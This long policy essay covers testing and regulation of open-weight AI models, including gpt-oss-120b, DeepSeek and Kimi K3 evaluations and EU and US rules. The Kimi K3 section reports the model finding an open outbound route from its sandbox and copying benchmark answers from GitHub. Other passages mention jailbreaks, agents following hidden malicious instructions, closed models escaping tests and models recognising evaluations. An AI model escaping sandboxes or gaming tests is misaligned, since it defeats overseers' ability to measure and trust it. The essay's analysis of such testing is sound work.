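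| Four biology tests from the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |

OpenAI had already classified o3 as below its "High" level in both fields. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss-120b might add slightly to the biological capability already available, but would not greatly advance it. OpenAI took these findings into account and published the weights.

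OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss-120b and designed the test itself, which is a reason for caution, though SecureBio took part and the research organisation METR gave feedback. The comparison with the Chinese models was also uneven, because OpenAI retrained only its own model. This probably made gpt-oss-120b look more dangerous relative to the others than it was, so the unevenness doesn't undermine the decision to release it.

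The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. o3 was a closed model, so OpenAI could monitor its use and ban customers. OpenAI also treated a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as "High" in biology in the month before it released gpt-oss-120b. An open-weight model about as capable as o3 may therefore have been only a little below the level that worried OpenAI. Zhang notes that on the test of practical knowledge, the best open and closed models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

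Wallace and colleagues list further weaknesses in their tests. Their training sets were small, and the cyber set included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools. They also didn't train it on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original data, although a determined attacker might. Most of the questions were harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. Casper and colleagues add that attackers can alter a model in many ways besides fine-tuning, such as merging it with another model or deleting some of its weights, and that testers have studied these much less.

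The study is good evidence that in August 2025 gpt-oss-120b gave attackers little that they could not already get from other models. It is weaker evidence about how much harm attackers could do with any of these models.

### Government tests of Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several open-weight models after release. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

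The differences in safeguards were much larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also built agents on the models and hid malicious instructions in the material they worked on. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than those based on leading American models. The agents that followed them sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords in a simulated environment.

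One of the four American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight and did not share the weakness, so these results don't show that openness makes models less safe.

CAISI's summary gives one combined jailbreak figure for the American models but doesn't specify which of the four it covers. If it is an equally weighted average of all four, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three answered none. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives a range of 5% to 12% for the American models, which would put gpt-oss lower still if it was among them. Either figure is far below DeepSeek's 94%, which suggests that DeepSeek did poorly mostly because the company had put little effort into safeguards.

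The evaluation was not politically neutral. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the announcement that it showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Presentation alone can't explain such a large difference in refusals, but a test by a body with no interest in the outcome would be more convincing.

A later evaluation also suggests that the developer's effort matters. In July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was potentially harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. GLM-5.2 still blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models, and it helped testers develop exploits. These tests covered only attacks through prompts.

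Other CAISI evaluations focused on capability. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American models. In May 2026, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated the American lead at about eight months. The testers first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science test to make sure that a low result would not come from a mistake in setting up the model.

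In their joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI gave each model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and measured how far it got towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any code they like on the target's machine. The best American models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

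The institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability.

The published assessment names no American open-weight model, so readers can't use it to separate the effect of openness from the effect of Moonshot's choices. It also doesn't describe any fine-tuning of Kimi K3, so a skilled attacker who fine-tuned the model might get further than step 17. The private testing company Irregular got similar results. Its paper *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved none of the company's hardest tasks, but made progress on them and worked more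 reliably than GLM-5.2 over long sessions.

### Kimi K3 looks up the answers

All these tests looked for particular abilities or weaknesses, but in August 2026 the American company Frontier Security reported something it had not been looking for.

Frontier was measuring how well Kimi K3 could defend computers. It ran the model in a sandbox, an environment meant to cut it off from the internet. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* explains that the sandbox blocked incoming traffic but not outgoing requests. Kimi K3 discovered this while inspecting its environment, which agents do routinely. It used ordinary commands to reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code, found the benchmark's reference solutions there, and used them to answer the test. It did not break into any other organisation's systems.

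Some early coverage, including a summary in The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), placed the escape in a British government test. According to Business Standard, the test was Frontier's own, and the company had built its sandbox on software from the UK AI Security Institute.

Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, called the behaviour "specification gaming", meeting the stated terms of a task in a way that defeats its purpose. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports a dispute over guardrails and the sandbox's configuration. Both may have contributed. A properly built sandbox would have kept Kimi K3 off the internet, but some companies using the model will make the same mistake as Frontier.

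The incident is poor evidence that open-weight models behave worse than closed ones. Singer argued that Kimi K3 lacked guardrails that leading laboratories build into their models. But closed models from American companies also escaped from tests that summer, and some then interacted with real systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Business Standard notes that the closed models were either unreleased or had deliberately weakened safeguards, whereas Kimi K3 was already in wide use.

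The Kimi K3 result is better evidence for open-ended testing. If Frontier had only counted correct answers, without looking at how the model got them, it would have overestimated Kimi K3's skill as a defender and learned nothing about its tendency to cheat. Wallace and colleagues had anticipated this trick. They blocked the websites they could identify that held solutions to their hacking puzzles, and saw no cheating, but testers can't anticipate every way a model might cheat.

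Frontier, an outside company, discovered Kimi K3's cheating within about three weeks of the model's launch, which supports the view that many testers find more problems than a single developer does. But Frontier found it by watching the model's actions, which customers of a closed service can often do too. Moonshot had already published the weights by the time the news came out.

Tse and colleagues exclude loss of human control over models from their framework because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it more likely. If they are right, open-weight developers need to check for this risk about as much as closed developers do. Open-weight developers also have more reason to check early.

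### Outside review and the decision to publish

Independent testers can catch mistakes that a developer's staff overlook, and they have less reason to want a good result. Tse and colleagues recommend giving these testers full access to the weights and the model's internal workings. An open-weight developer has little reason to refuse, since it is about to release the weights to everyone.

Getting the timing right is harder. SecureBio finished its work on gpt-oss-120b before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so its comparison left out two of the three Chinese models. To test Kimi K3 before its weights were published, the British and American institutes had only the days after it launched as a service, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

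The developer must then decide what to do with the results. Tse and colleagues, who want stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, sort releases into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips the model's safeguards or maliciously retrains it, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should release the model in stages or only to approved users. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release.

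The green zone's condition is the most important because a developer can't meet it by testing only the model as shipped. By this standard, the results from the retrained version of gpt-oss-120b mattered far more than the original's near-total refusals.

Developers using the framework choose a zone by weighing the model's abilities, its likely attackers and the conditions of its use against society's ability to cope. The framework sets no numerical boundary between the zones, so the choice depends heavily on the judgement of a company that may want to publish the model. A government could not easily check whether the company had chosen the right zone.

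Tse and colleagues' framework gives GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.ai first let selected security companies evaluate the model in controlled settings, then offered it more widely as a service, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations. Z.ai employees helped write the framework, so this is partly the company's account of its own conduct. Even so, this order gave outsiders a chance to find problems while Z.ai could still act on them.

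### What developers publish

Few developers have reported this kind of testing. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten model families and found published tests of a deliberately altered model for only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss. The other nine included models from Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Nvidia, IBM and Microsoft. None of the ten developers reported a staged release.

They also examined several image and video models that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. None of the models' developers reported testing altered versions either. This omission is worrying because people have already altered open image models to produce sexual images of children.

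The later and larger review by Paskov's group found similar gaps. Some developers may have run tests without publishing the results, but unpublished tests don't help others decide whether to trust a model. Nvidia, IBM and Microsoft signed the July letter, which praised openness for letting outsiders examine models. Outsiders could do this more efficiently if developers disclosed which attacks they had already tried and what happened.

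Casper and colleagues also warn that, without a common test, a developer can choose an attack that its safeguards happen to resist and report that the model is hard to tamper with. Their proposed remedy includes shared benchmarks that cover many kinds of alteration, but the two toolkits they found covered only some.

### What a test can miss

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. One reason is that a model may succeed at a task only some of the time. Kimi K3 completed the attack on the simulated company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, a tester who tried only five times would have had a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing no success, and might have reported that the model could not do it.

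More attempts would reduce this problem, but testers also have to choose the right fine-tuning setup, including the data, the amount of training and the size of each adjustment. Casper and colleagues say that trying every combination would take far too much computing power, and nobody yet knows which combinations testers can safely skip.

A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every step in the table. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the most advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and they recommend that developers disclose whether their safety monitoring covers a model's whole chain of reasoning or only its final answers.

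Even an accurate result can become outdated. Gpt-oss-120b did badly at hacking partly because it managed its time poorly and stopped too soon. Wallace and colleagues cite research in which better surrounding software helped models keep track of a task and divide up the work. Someone could write such software for gpt-oss-120b next year and get better results from the same weights. Casper and colleagues write that a small amount of fine-tuning, or letting a model reason for longer, has sometimes raised its abilities well above what its developer advertised.

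Tse and colleagues recommend testing a model again whenever its developer changes its training data, training methods, structure, tools or release method. This works well for developers of closed models, who make most of those changes themselves, but outsiders change open-weight models, often without telling anyone. The developer of an open-weight model can repeat its tests when a powerful new tool appears, but by then it can no longer withhold the weights.

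Testing closed models is becoming harder too. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive evaluations, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could respond by strengthening the safeguards on its own service, whereas an open-weight developer with the same result would have to decide whether to publish the weights.

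### What testing costs

Wallace and colleagues give a budget for their hypothetical attacker but not the cost of their own study. The computing for a basic test can be cheap. O'Brien's group retrained their small models for about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per processor. Retraining a model with a trillion or more parameters would cost far more. AISI put the price of one long simulated network attack with GLM 5.2 at $46, so ten attempts would cost $460.

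Expert time is probably a large part of the cost. Scientists wrote more than 100 procedures for OpenAI's new biology test alone, and the researchers kept 52. Another 12 scientists with doctorates then took the test to provide a human score for comparison. A small company probably could not do this for each release. It could use tests written by others, as OpenAI did for much of its study, but the most sensitive questions are often not public.

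These costs are a bigger burden for small developers. If a thorough test costs $1 million, that is 1% of the budget for a company that spends $100 million on a model, but half the budget for one that spends $2 million. The smaller company's model is probably also less dangerous, so the test may find less.

Tse and colleagues therefore recommend simpler evaluations for models well below the frontier and the most intensive evaluations for open releases that exceed the best closed models. A developer would still need some testing to show which group its model belongs in.

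Many small developers avoid part of the cost of red-teaming by starting from someone else's weights. Under the approach Tse and colleagues recommend, a company that fine-tunes gpt-oss-120b to write discharge letters could focus its testing on what its changes affected, because OpenAI published its worst-case results. A company that started from one of the other nine families would have no such published results to build on.

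## What the law requires of open-weight developers

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to run its worst-case test of gpt-oss-120b. The European Union requires developers to red-team a model only if it is very capable, and gpt-oss-120b seems to fall below that threshold. US federal law does not require red-teaming for any model, open or closed.

### The EU's rules for ordinary models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. These rules apply to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so Moonshot in Beijing has the same duties as Mistral in Paris. Uploading the weights to a public site such as Hugging Face counts as putting the model on the market.

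Under Article 53, every developer of a general-purpose model must:

1. keep technical documentation for regulators, including how it tested the model and what it found;
2. give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
4. publish a summary of the training data.

Article 53(2) exempts developers who release a model as free and open source from the first two duties. The other two still apply, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it. Qualifying developers outside the EU also don't have to appoint an EU representative.

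The exemption therefore covers records of testing. It does not remove any duty to test, because the Act does not require developers to red-team ordinary general-purpose models, whether open or closed.

The European Commission explained in its July 2025 guidelines which models count as free and open source. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, alter and pass on the model, though it may require them to credit the developer or to share their own versions on the same terms. The developer can't charge for any of this or restrict the model to people who buy its support services. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it.

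A model does not count as open source under EU law if its licence restricts it to research, bans commercial use, or limits the number of users. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, so Llama fails the European Commission's test even though almost anyone can download it. The Apache licence of gpt-oss-120b passes. None of the conditions for open-source status requires a developer to publish its training data, so many models that are, strictly speaking, only open-weight still qualify.

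### Where the exemption stops

The last sentence of Article 53(2) withholds the exemption from systemic-risk models. Article 51 defines these as models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act has the Commission presume that a model qualifies if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it (each is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers).

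The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its abilities or number of users.

A common rule of thumb, which the Commission accepts, gives a rough figure for a language model:

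training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training data

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 uses all of its 405 billion parameters for each token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, so training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold.

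For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI has published the computing time instead, 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, which gives an upper limit of roughly 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Developers rarely get half of a processor's maximum, so the true figure is probably lower. OpenAI would also have had to count some other computing, such as any it used to generate training data, so this estimate is not conclusive.

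The threshold is a poor guide to danger because it can include weaker models and miss capable ones. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code warned that hundreds of models could exceed it within a few years, many of them far less capable than the best. Kimi K2 was below the threshold, but CAISI judged a later version the most capable Chinese model at the time. Developers of efficient open-weight models may avoid the presumption even when their models deserve a close look, unless the Commission designates those models.

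Article 55 adds four duties for the developer of a systemic-risk model. The developer must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its hardware from intruders. These duties apply even if the model has an open licence. The Act's preamble states that a model's transparency and open-source licence are not enough to excuse its developer from them.

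The testing duty usually stays with the original developer, even after other people alter the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Llama 3.1, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. A person who spends $200 on removing a model's refusals uses far less than this, so the original developer has to anticipate such changes when it tests.

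### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 doesn't specify what adversarial testing involves. A voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the European Commission and published in July 2025, provides much of the detail. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. Those that choose not to follow it must satisfy the Commission that their own methods are adequate. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers testing and applies only to systemic-risk models.

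The chapter lists "red-teaming and other methods of adversarial testing" as an example of an evaluation method, along with benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. Signatories choose the methods that suit the model and the risk, but their evaluations must include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties".

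The Act itself requires adversarial testing, so a signatory can't use this freedom of choice to avoid it, and EU lawmakers would have to amend the Act to exempt open-weight developers. Open-ended testing is named only in the code, and a revised code could drop it without a vote in the European Parliament.

Signatories also agree to draw out a model's abilities in their tests at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, by fine-tuning it if appropriate, and to check whether their safeguards hold up against fine-tuning and jailbreaks. The chapter's definition of a "model" normally includes versions with few or no safeguards. For a developer about to publish weights, these commitments amount to worst-case testing, though the chapter doesn't use the term.

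The drafters evidently thought that releasing a model's weights could add to the risk. They list a developer's release strategy and a model's "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the possible sources of systemic risk, and suggest keeping the weights private at first as a possible safeguard. Signatories may put a model on the market only if they judge its risks acceptable, with a margin for error in case safeguards later fail.

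Besides testing the model themselves, signatories must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test it. If they search early and find nobody suitable, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days, they may go ahead but must account for the added uncertainty. They must also give evaluators enough time, and the chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. If external evaluators had started testing Kimi K3 the day Moonshot launched it as a service, they would have had about a third of that time before the weights came out.

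Openness makes one commitment easier to keep. After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of their model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights is one accepted way to do this, but it may not be enough if the developer has published only the version that refuses harmful requests and kept a less restricted one private.

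### Lighter duties for "similarly safe" models

A signatory can skip some of this work if its model is about as safe as an older one, called the safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter appeared or have passed a full risk assessment that the Commission's AI Office has on file. The signatory must also know the reference model well. If another company made it, the signatory needs everything required for a full assessment, including the weights. The weights alone will rarely be enough, so downloading gpt-oss-120b would not usually let a company claim that its own model is equally safe.

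The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The signatory foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability, apart from small increases that add no material risk.
3. The signatory knows of no other difference, including a difference in safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

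Suppose a developer's older model scored 70 on a test of general ability, 60 on a virology test and 50 on a hacking test. Its new model scores 70, 59 and 65 on the same tests. If the other conditions hold, the new model may count as similarly safe for biological weapons. Its hacking score is higher, so it doesn't count as similarly safe for cyberattacks, and the developer still needs outside evaluators for that risk.

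If a model qualifies for a given risk, its developer doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk before release and doesn't have to offer independent evaluators free access afterwards. If the whole model qualifies, the developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of its risk report. It still has to identify the risks and run its own tests, because otherwise it couldn't show that the conditions hold.

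Developers of both closed and open-weight models can use the route, but openness gives a model no advantage and may make it harder to qualify. If a developer published the weights of a model that matched its older closed one, the third condition would be hard to meet, because the older model had filters and account monitoring that the download would lack. The first condition might also fail, because strangers could fine-tune the model in private.

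Another weakness resembles the problem of ten small steps. Once a developer has assessed a similarly safe model and reported the assessment, that model can apparently become the reference for the next one, so small increases could add up without outside evaluators having seen any of the models in between. The third condition should prevent this, but only if the developer notices that the increases are adding up.

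### The waiver for security measures

The chapter also exempts some models from its security measures, and people could easily mistake this for an exemption from testing. Signatories normally have to protect their models' weights from theft by attackers, including a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model is exempt from these measures if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download.

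A developer can skip the security measures if somebody else has published a stronger model, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. This waiver benefits a closed developer with a weak model as much as an open-weight developer. The security measures also end for any model once its developer publishes the weights, because there is nothing left to steal. Neither provision excuses anyone from evaluating the model.

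### Who has signed, and what the Commission can enforce

The Commission's first list of signatories to the code, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list either, so several of the most important developers of open-weight models had not signed. They still have to comply with Article 55 if they offer systemic-risk models in the EU.

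The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models for breaches. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. This later deadline does not cover gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released three days after the duties began to apply.

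The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall cannot remove copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. The Act's preamble says early notification is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because compliance may be harder to secure after release. A fine may also have little effect on a foreign company with no staff or sales in the EU.

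### Federal testing in the United States

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the government to require companies training the largest models to report their red-teaming results. The order made no exception for open weights. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gives officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using secret benchmarks of cyber ability. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials cannot use this section of the order to require developers to get a licence or approval to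 publish a model.

The order doesn't mention open weights. Officials excluded them later, when they worked out the details in a framework that they presented to companies at the White House on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed-source models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks". The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

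Reports differ on whose open models the officials meant. Bloomberg, in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, reported that officials told American companies their Chinese rivals' models would not face the tests. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes an exemption for models made by US companies. A definition limited to closed-source models would exempt both groups, so the reporters had probably heard about the same rule and stressed different consequences. Nobody outside the meetings could check, because the White House did not publish the framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that it had no plans to do so.

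The word "exempt" overstates the decision, because no developer was required to take part. But officials did remove one way for a willing open-weight developer to have its model tested for dangerous cyber abilities before publishing it. The tests cover only cyber abilities, so even a closed model that goes through them isn't checked for biological risks or given open-ended testing.

### A decision under review

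Officials may have had doubts from the start about leaving out open-weight models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies at the same meetings that they were considering adding them. On 12 August, WIRED reported a firmer plan to add open models to the framework once they reached the frontier, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026).

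*Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), a Russian account of the WIRED report, says officials had in mind the level of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The officials expected to make the change within months but had not published thresholds or a list of models. If they meant cyber ability, the bar was high enough that Kimi K3, which had weaker results at developing exploits, might not have reached it.

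CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework, which officials had finalised in August, was still secret. On 29 September six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they promise internal controls, risk reviews, audits and evaluations by third parties. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, so it doesn't create a legal duty to test either.

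Some kind of compulsory rule has become more likely since then. On 4 October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, with 120 days to make recommendations, so it should report around the beginning of February 2027. Its head, Jay Clayton, is considering making incident reporting mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A Reuters story, published in The Business Times as *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, reports that the task force has already said developers must report security incidents.

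Open-weight developers have a harder time reporting incidents well than testing well, because they may never hear about incidents that involve private copies of their models.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest requirements apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

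SB 53 requires a developer to describe its own way of assessing risk. In practice this means some testing, but the law doesn't list required tests, and the developer decides how thorough to be. A developer that promised worst-case testing in its framework and then skipped it would break the law, while a less careful one could comply by promising less.

The law has no exemption for open weights. It counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to others to use, modify or copy, which includes releasing the weights for download. The developer's framework must explain how it protects unreleased weights, so that requirement no longer applies to a model once its weights are public, as in the EU.

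Under one definition in California's SB 53, developers don't have to count the risk from information a model provides if people can already get much the same information from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can cite a textbook as such a source, but not a model that another company has already released. The baseline for measuring marginal risk therefore doesn't rise as more models are released.

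New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also doesn't exempt open weights. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to describe their testing in detail, including whether someone could modify a model to make it more dangerous. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Under the amended law, large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them.

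The high threshold probably matters more to open-weight developers than the lack of an exemption. By the estimates above, training Kimi K2 took about a thirtieth of the computation that would make it a frontier model in California, and training gpt-oss-120b took less than a tenth. OpenAI has duties under SB 53 if its largest closed models exceed the threshold, but it could probably publish another model like gpt-oss-120b without reporting any risk assessment for it.

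### The reasons officials give

In the Act's preamble, EU lawmakers justified the exemption in Article 53(2) on the grounds that free and open-source software contributes to research and can bring growth to the European economy, and that a developer who publishes a model's weights and architecture already provides a good deal of transparency. They did not claim that open models are safer. They made no exception for open models in the rules for systemic-risk models, which address serious risks.

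The American reasons are harder to establish, since the framework is secret. The Straits Times reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a security conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development and innovation". He also thought any such regime would be out of date within 48 hours. These arguments would apply equally to closed models, which officials nevertheless put into the framework.

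There was also a practical reason for leaving out Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that the framework relies on developers who choose to cooperate, and quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer's view that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". This doesn't explain why an American company that wanted to cooperate should be left out.

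Competition with other countries is a concern throughout the policy. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House's summary of the June order, lists keeping the United States the global leader in AI among the order's aims, along with stronger cybersecurity. American officials have sometimes reached the opposite conclusion about openness and safety from the signatories of the July letter. Clayton warned in October that people can put open-source models to "nefarious" uses once the models are released, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

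Safety is a factor in the EU code's two concessions, but they depend on how a model compares with others, and a closed model can qualify for both.

| Rule | Who is covered | Testing duty | What openness changes | Reason officially given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | None to red-team; keep records of any testing | Lifts two documentation duties, including those records | Innovation, growth and existing transparency |
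| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of systemic-risk models | Adversarial testing | Nothing | Openness does not excuse a developer from managing systemic risk |
| EU code, "similarly safe" route | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Own tests remain; outside evaluators not required | Nothing directly; may make the conditions harder to meet | Effort should match the risk, without repeating assessments |
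| EU code, security waiver | Signatories whose model is weaker than a downloadable one | Unaffected | A stronger public model removes the duty to guard a weaker one | None stated; theft would add little risk |
| US federal framework, August 2026 | Developers of leading closed models who volunteer | None; up to 30 days of government cyber tests by agreement | Reportedly excludes the model; officials planned to change this | None published; officials speak of innovation |
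| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow one's own plan for assessing risk | No exemption | None needed |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish and follow a safety plan | No exemption | None needed |

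## Whether the safety argument can justify dropping the testing duty

Some people defend an exemption partly on safety grounds, but neither EU lawmakers nor American officials have publicly justified their rules with a finding that open models are safer.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, defended the American exemption in the Washington Examiner article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). A week later, Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that officials should end it.

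Oktenli asks for less than his headline suggests. He opposes a federal review before release, but he wants open-weight developers to publish evaluations of their models that other people can reproduce. Exempting developers from a duty to red-team, such as the one in EU law, would go further and need stronger arguments. Three common arguments concern safety: the public will test the model anyway, testing safeguards is pointless if users can remove them, and the release adds little risk. The arguments about small developers and foreign competitors concern cost and competition, so their strength doesn't depend on whether open models are safer.

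### The public will test the model anyway

A developer might pay 20 people to attack its model for a month. Once the weights are public, thousands of people with other skills, languages and motives can attack it for free, and most of them have no stake in a good result. Oktenli points out that they can also reproduce each other's findings and develop defences. On this view, the developer's tests mostly duplicate work that the public will soon do better, and the money would be better spent on repairs. Outsiders can be quick. Frontier Security caught Kimi K3 looking up test answers within about three weeks of the model's launch.

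Attackers get an open model's weights on the same day as the volunteers who test it. If the volunteers find a flaw a month later, it remains in every copy that nobody replaces. Less famous models may not attract enough volunteers to find the flaw at all.

In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025), David Atkinson, a former lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its models, objects to what he calls "open-source exceptionalism". This is the idea that openness entitles developers to exemptions that closed developers don't get. Most of his paper is about copyright, privacy and contracts, but he also disputes the view, which he attributes to Ai2's chief executive Ali Farhadi, that openness is the best route to safety. Atkinson replies that attackers can learn from open research too, and that anyone who downloads a model can undo its safety improvements.

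He also cites David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus, who found that AI developers readily acknowledged harms but considered addressing them somebody else's job. An exemption could make this worse, because the developer would leave testing to the public while many users would assume that a well-known company had already done it.

Atkinson is less convincing when he contrasts open models with closed ones that benefit from "rigorous pre-release safety testing". In the summer after he wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their closed models had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations, as The Straits Times reported. Those failures are a reason to test closed models more carefully, but they don't make testing open models any less useful.

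Outsiders may still be the better testers, as an advocate of exemption could argue. A developer can use them before it publishes the weights by first offering the model as a hosted service, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. A law could let the developer count their work towards its testing duty, but somebody would still have to test the model before the weights are released.

### Safeguards can be removed, so testing them is pointless

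Testers who measure how often a model refuses harmful requests are testing a version that serious attackers won't use. Oktenli argues more broadly that a federal test of the original model could be out of date within days, because after release people fine-tune the model, compress it, connect it to tools and create thousands of variants. The test could still give users "a misleading government-approved glow". False reassurance is harmful because a hospital that trusts the government's test may skip its own.

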